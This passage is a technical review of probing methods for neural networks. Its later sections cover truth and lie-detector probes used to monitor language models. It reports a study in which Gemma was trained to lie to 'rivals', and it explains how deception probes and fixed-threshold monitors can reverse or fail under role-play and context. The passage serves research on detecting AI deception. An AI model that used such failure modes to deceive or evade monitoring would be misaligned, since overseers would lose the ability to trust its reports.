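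| Ranking | Predictions changed as intended | Units moved |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 44 |
| Linear probe | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian probe | 25% | 96 |

This order is nearly the reverse of that in the accuracy tests, where the difference in means usually came last of the three. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference in means is better at finding the units the model uses.

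However, this test favours ranking by difference in means. The intervention moves each unit in proportion to its difference in means, and this ranking selects the units where that difference is largest, so it changes the activations more for the same number of units. Comparing interventions of equal total size would be fairer. This objection applies less to the comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings, where the ranking with the less accurate classifier did better.

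Information can also remain fully readable while the model's performance drops. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". They identified two groups of attention heads. Pattern heads represent the abstract pattern similarly whether the sequence uses English words, German words or symbols. Answer heads raise the probability of the right answer when their outputs on a normal prompt replace their outputs on a scrambled one.

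Pinier and colleagues then set heads to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. Removing answer heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, and removing pattern heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more. Some of this gap is expected because they had chosen the answer heads for their effect on answers. The pattern heads clearly mattered too, so the two groups differ in degree.

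In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later pattern heads every time. The classifier only had to distinguish eight patterns, so it could score perfectly even if some information had been lost.

A distractor could likewise leave a probe perfectly accurate while the model answers wrongly. Kukreja and colleagues found something similar with facts. An irrelevant prefix left the signal about "Germany" intact at the subject but lowered the logit of "Berlin".

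### Probes over a few neurons

A sparse probe uses at most $k$ units, so it is a compromise between one unit and a whole layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes on the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to detect more than 100 properties of text.

Many neurons in the early layers seemed to detect a particular two-word phrase but also responded to many unrelated ones. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", and each also responded to various other phrases. Adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. If each neuron had an activation of 1 for "social security" and for its own separate set of other phrases, and 0 otherwise, the sum would be 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase.

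Gurnee and colleagues point out that only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. An irrelevant sentence earlier in the prompt therefore can't add a second phrase at that token, although attention could still change the activations there. A unit that mixes several two-word phrases may be less affected by added text than a unit that mixes several topics, since one passage can cover many topics at once.

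A probe over several neurons can also beat a single neuron by combining neurons that each cover part of a category, even if it cancels no interference. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, each active for the names of that sport's athletes. No single one covers every sport, so a probe for "athlete" could combine them.

They also found single neurons that seem dedicated to one broad property of the text, such as being in French. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The French neuron is also active for French names in text written in other languages, so an English sentence that mentions one could mislead anyone who used this neuron to detect French.

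A probe's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the examples it has to reject. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of titles that the neuron detects with the share of its activations that are on titles. But in full text, less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

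The monarch unit in AlexNet had the same problem, since false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. Section headings cause false alarms in this neuron, as foxes do in the two-unit probe.

### Single units and ensembles in a face network

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) compared single units with combinations of units in a face-recognition network that describes each face with 512 units. They tested how well random subsets of those units could identify 3,531 people, classify gender, and estimate the angle of the head.

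Identification needed few units. The network's AUROC for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, and 0.72 with two. Gender classification was 91.1% accurate with all the units and became steadily less accurate with fewer. Estimates of head angle were off by an average of 7.35 degrees with all the units, but were no better than chance with 32.

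| | Share of a single unit's variance explained, on average | Performance with all 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | AUROC near 1 |
| Gender | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Head angle | 0.20% | Average error of 7.35 degrees |

By a rough calculation, many such weak units can classify gender accurately when combined. If gender explains 0.45% of the variance in a unit's normally distributed activation, the best threshold on that unit classifies about 53% of faces correctly. Combining 512 independent units of this kind would give about 94%, slightly above the accuracy Parde and colleagues measured.

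A probe can read head angle from all of these units together, along directions that carry little information about identity, although a researcher examining one unit at a time would probably conclude that the units ignore angle. A probe for identity can avoid interference from head angle by reading other directions. No single unit separates the two, because identity, gender and angle all contribute to every unit.

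Two quite different lists of units could also be equally good for identification, since random subsets of the same size performed about equally well. A distractor might therefore change which units rank highest without making the probe less accurate, so the probe's accuracy and the stability of its list need separate tests.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports a related problem with decoding scores for biological neurons. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex, the most informative neurons, about 5% of the total, were enough to bring the scores close to their maximum. The scores also barely differed between groups of neurons with very different response patterns.

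Parde and colleagues used photographs that varied naturally in angle, but they didn't test whether a distractor, such as a second face or another object, would affect the units or the probes.

### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs to a probe

If each SAE feature represented one concept, a probe could use the relevant features and ignore any others that a distractor activates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. It compared probes that used up to 128 SAE features, chosen by difference in means, with dense probes, which read the model's activation vector directly.

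For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several probing methods, first without SAE probes and then with them. With plenty of clean training data, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other.

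Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels to study label noise. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression on dense activations at any noise level. However, the experiment tested learning from bad labels, and its inputs contained no distractors.

The test closest to distraction used eight tasks with altered test prompts. Three translated the prompts into another language, three changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used unusually difficult examples. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these prompts.

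For example, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French prompts, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Spurious features explained much less of the failure. When Kantamneni and colleagues cut the probe from eight features to the single most relevant one, its AUROC on the French prompts rose by only 0.024.

A good description of a feature didn't predict how well it would transfer either. A feature described as responding to laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the French test, and the "living room" feature scored 0.64. With 300 test prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

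The apparent advantage of SAE probes also depended on which dense probes they were compared with. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes outperformed dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could combine features from every token, then fell to 8.7% when dense probes could also use every token.

Translating a prompt or changing its names replaces parts of it, but a distractor leaves the original question in place, so a "living room" feature that fails on French might still work in an English prompt with an irrelevant sentence added. But the results show that a probe built from interpretable features isn't automatically more robust than a dense one.

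### The case for single units

Even when probes are more accurate, single units are easier to intervene on and have less capacity to memorise.

A probe's weights can detect a concept, but adding them to the activations doesn't necessarily produce that concept. In the two-unit example, the probe (0.6, 0.8) is good at detecting a dog among bicycles, but adding it to the activations imitates a fox (cosine similarity 0.96) more closely than a dog (0.89). This is because the probe's direction partly corrects for bicycles, and a dog's effect on the activations doesn't include that correction.

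With a single unit, a researcher reads and changes the same quantity. Gurnee and colleagues could zero the French neuron and measure the effect on each language directly. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, changing more units eventually caused more errors without producing more of the intended changes. However, a single unit can carry several concepts, so changing it may affect concepts other than the one under study.

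A probe over more units can memorise more examples. A linear probe over 768 units can fit any assignment of two labels to 769 examples, unless the examples' activations all lie on one hyperplane. A threshold on one unit can do this for only two examples. Fan and colleagues found a similar tendency with random units, where accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.92 as the number of units increased from 30 to 100.

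Kantamneni and colleagues found a case where a single feature seemed less affected by bad training labels. The dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using one SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe over 128 features, which agreed more often than a dense probe. All three had about the same accuracy overall, so the single feature must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

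Searching for the best single unit can produce a match by chance. A neuron that is active at random on half of all examples has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels exactly, so a layer of 3,072 such neurons would contain three exact matches on average. A researcher who picks one of these matches needs new examples to test whether it detects anything, and new distractors to test whether it still does when other material is present.

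## Do probe directions keep their meaning as context accumulates?

A probe fitted on short prompts can reverse during a conversation, scoring false answers above true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this in the open language model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, a factuality probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, but it still ranked answers about basic science correctly.

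### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They ran each question twice, once followed by each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to predict from these activations whether the answer was factual. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

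$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\big[\phi(q,a_q^+)-\phi(q,a_q^-)\big]$$

Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1 for the question about sound. That question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 instead. A general preference for "Yes" cancels out because the two answers are correct equally often.

Any change that moves all the scores by the same amount also cancels out of the margin. In a conversation about the model's consciousness, scores for all answers shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side. A shift like that would affect a monitor with a fixed threshold, as it did Mei and Ma's safety classifiers. The margin is a sum, so a few questions can dominate it. For example, contributions of 1, 1 and −5 give a negative margin even though the probe ranks the answers correctly for two of the three questions.

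### Opposite day

The first test was a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. The model's scripted replies then include two false answers. On new science questions, the probe's margin fell after the announcement and turned negative after these false answers. An ethics probe fitted in the same way also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed both reversals, with more noise.

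On ordinary prompts, the factual answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on them may learn to detect the expected answer instead of the factual one. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by their true answers. They used this probe in the main experiments, but its output reversed anyway on questions about the conversation's topic.

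The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong, so the probe's reversal matched a change in behaviour. Generic knowledge stayed stable except on the identity questions, which isn't surprising after a script in which the model claims to be a god. The percentages for consciousness are all multiples of 1/22, so that set may have had as few as 22 questions. The chakras result is also easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because whether a model has conscious experiences is disputed.

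Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe best classified held-out generic questions, including after the conversations under study. This choice favours the finding that generic facts stayed stable, but their analysis of other layers suggests that it matters little. Factuality became reliably decodable around layers 24 to 26, and the conditions kept the same order from there on.

### What the controls changed

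The main conversations were scripts that Gemma hadn't written. When Lampinen and colleagues held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the probe reversed in much the same way. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that playing a role matters more than reading the content. But the stories and conversations also differ in how directly they assert the claims tested, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of playing a role.

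A single later exchange could undo part of the reversal. The user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the scripted model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the correct side but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12B version showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4B version showed little change, possibly because the 4B model processed the conversation less well. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't run the main experiment on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

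The steering experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer will be "Yes". Without a prior conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the conversation, it made "No" more likely. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar in both contexts. This shows that an intervention tested on short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation. It doesn't show that the factuality direction itself drives the answers, because the two directions come from different tokens.

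### Roles and distractors

Only some of these contexts are distractors. The opposite-day instruction changes the correct response, so a probe for the expected answer should reverse. The chakras conversation is a distractor if the user now wants a factual answer, but it changes the task if the user wants the character to continue. Asking explicitly for a factual answer out of character, with and without the conversation, would remove this ambiguity.

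But the conversation about chakras is irrelevant to a question about sound in space. The questions about general facts are therefore the closest these experiments come to testing distraction, and on those questions the probe direction kept its meaning fairly well.

Probes for other properties can also keep working through a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models instructed to adopt a high or low level of each state. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated high from low in all 32 combinations of model and state, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. The gap narrowed from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. These conversations were an easier test than the chakras script because they did not reverse the meaning of the states.

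### How separation can grow while a probe fails

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reports that context generally increases the separation between true and false statements. This does not necessarily contradict the reversals in Gemma, because the two studies measure different things.

Adarsh and colleagues told four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support or refute a statement, with or without a passage of context. They recorded activations just before the first output token and subtracted those for the false completion from those for the true one. With $v_{nc}$ as this "truth vector" without context and $v_c$ as the vector with it, they computed

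$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_c\cdot v_{nc}}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_{nc}\|},\qquad R=\frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_{nc}\|^2}$$

The angle $\theta$ measures how far context turns the vector, and $R$ measures how much context stretches it. The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more closely aligned in the middle layers. In later layers the angle mostly levelled off, though in three of the models it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

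In the final layer, $R$ ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 and was significantly above 1 in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. $R$ uses squared lengths, so the largest value corresponds to a vector only 16% longer. The increase was usually larger in the middle layers.

A longer vector can still defeat a probe fitted without context. Suppose the truth vector is (1, 0) on a clean prompt and (−0.5, 1) after some context:

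| | Clean prompt | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the truth vector | 1 | 1.25 |
| Angle from the clean vector | 0° | 117° |
| Margin of the old probe, with weights (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |

True and false statements are further apart than before, and a probe refitted to the new vector would separate them easily, but the old probe ranks them in the wrong order. Both results can hold for the same model because Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed, whereas Adarsh and colleagues computed a new vector for each context.

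Another limitation of the measures in Adarsh and colleagues is that neither $\theta$ nor $R$ depends on which completion is true. Swapping the true and false labels for a statement reverses both vectors and leaves $\theta$ and $R$ unchanged. They measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, so they can't show that the model now represents a falsehood as true.

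Adarsh and colleagues also compared relevant passages with five kinds of random context, from strings of characters to passages that belonged to other statements. In the two larger models, relevant context turned the vector significantly more than random context did in 51 of 80 comparisons. In the two smaller models, it did so in only 11 of 80, but it stretched the vector more in 68 of 80. These counts are not corrected for multiple tests. The clearest effect in the larger models came from passages that contradicted the models' knowledge, which turned the vector 12 to 22 degrees further than random context did.

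These comparisons use only statements for which the model followed all the instructions. In one dataset of passages that agreed with the model's knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B followed the instructions only 41% of the time when the passage was present. The excluded statements may be those where the passage had the strongest influence.

### When rotation matters

Adding a short question to a prompt can change the direction a probe learns. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, put "Is the following correct?" before statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple facts fitted on these prompts were almost perpendicular to those fitted on the bare statements, and in some layers the bare-statement probes performed much worse on the new prompts. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned probes, so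 the change seems to come from asking for a judgement rather than from the particular wording.

Poulis and colleagues needed that performance test because two probes can point in very different directions and still give the same scores. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the second unit hardly varies. Their cosine similarity is −0.92, but they rank examples nearly identically because the second unit adds little to the differences between examples.

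Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the similarity with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

If the first unit has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001, the corrected similarity is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to the other, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The angle between two probe directions is therefore weak evidence on its own that context changed what a probe measures.

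### Did the probe find a correlate of truth?

A probe's output can reverse even though the truth remains readable. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be measuring either one, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

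Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, but it also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from the added variety.

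The reversal can occur with just two units. One carries the truth, $t$, as 1 or −1, and the other carries twice the expected answer, $2e$. If $e=t$ in the training data, a probe with an L2 penalty learns weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so its score is proportional to $t+4e=5t$. If the context then makes $e=-t$, the score becomes proportional to $-3t$ and its sign reverses, even though the first unit hasn't changed.

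Lampinen and colleagues had already guarded against this confusion by training on opposite-day prompts. But at least one other correlate remains, because a speaker who plays opposite day still knows the real answer.

| Possible target of the probe | Ordinary prompts | Opposite day | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factual answer | True | True | True |
| The answer the model should give | True | False | False |
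| What the model's current character takes to be true | True | True | False |

The training data covered the first two kinds of context, which rule out the second target but not the third. A probe that tracks the character's view would work in both training conditions and then reverse when the topic is chakras. This explanation fits the results, including the swings during the argument about consciousness, but nobody has tested it directly on those conversations.

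### Did the model's beliefs change?

The swings and the quick correction favour the role-playing explanation, which Lampinen and colleagues prefer, because a lasting change in what the model represents as true should not switch with every speaker. However, the correction was incomplete, and the probe's score alone can't show whether the model would rely on the false claim elsewhere.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and measured how far claims that the character would have believed, but that are now known to be false, moved towards the probe's range for true statements. In the behavioural tests, they challenged a claim the model had asserted with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

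The comparison models were trained on harmful material until they showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broadly harmful behaviour. The shift is measured on a scale from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
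| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The table isn't a strict ranking because the claims differ between rows. The misaligned model's shift, for example, is for claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible. Still, a model can speak convincingly in character without relying on the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues also found little change in the truth representation when they created the character with a prompt or with examples in context.

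That seems to disagree with the reversal in Gemma, possibly because the persona prompts describe a character's identity and era, while the chakras script has the model repeatedly make claims about the subject of the test questions. A useful experiment would test the character and the claims each without the other.

Several measures of confidence are needed because they can diverge. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked four in Qwen2.5 7B across conversations about 200 trivia questions. In the "persist" condition, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 while a probe's score rose by 0.15. In the "persuade" condition, the probability the model assigned to its answer being true fell by 0.26, but the probe's average score hardly changed.

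The explanations make different predictions about the chakras conversation:

| Test after the conversation | If the model is playing a role | If the represented belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a factual answer out of character | It answers correctly again | It still gives the false answer |
| Ask an unrelated-looking question that depends on the claim | The claim has little influence | The model reasons from the claim |
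| Change the speaker or the role | The probe changes with it | The probe stays reversed |

Either column is compatible with the probe having found a correlate. Researchers could test this by fitting a new probe on chakra questions in many roles, labelled by the true answer, and then applying it to held-out roles. If the new probe worked there, it would mean that the original probe had missed information that was still present.

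### Training probes on varied contexts

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth, such as definitions, logic and fiction. The probes transferred well between these types but were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two harder datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to please a user. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

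But that joint probe must separate honest from dishonest responses as the labels define them in each context, and the labels don't always match factual truth. In the dataset with the pretended dishonesty, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because those statements break the user's expectation. Steering with a direction shared by all the datasets slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while directions specific to one type of truth improved it.

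*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) supports training with reversed prompts. A standard truth probe scored 0.628, close to chance, on models playing characters who contradict the facts. Reading the activations at the end of the turn and using the chat format helped. Adding questions that force the opposite answer gave the most robust probe. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples follow the same idea but didn't prevent the reversal, so success probably depends on which contexts the test includes.

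Fitting a probe on data from several turns may also help. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement between models at each turn of a discussion. The directions became more similar as the discussion went on, which suggests that fitting a probe only on the opening turn would work poorly. The final method pools activations from all turns to get one direction.

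Refitting a probe for each context can create its own problems. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B in the secret-bit game. On one prompt, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth, while a probe frozen from a reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials. In another test, where the model had to infer the bit instead of reading it, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 and refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes.

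Fitting a probe on mixed contexts also requires labelled examples of the contexts where it might fail. Researchers can easily produce these in a game with a known secret bit, but the designers of a monitor may have none for a deployed model with no known cases of deception.
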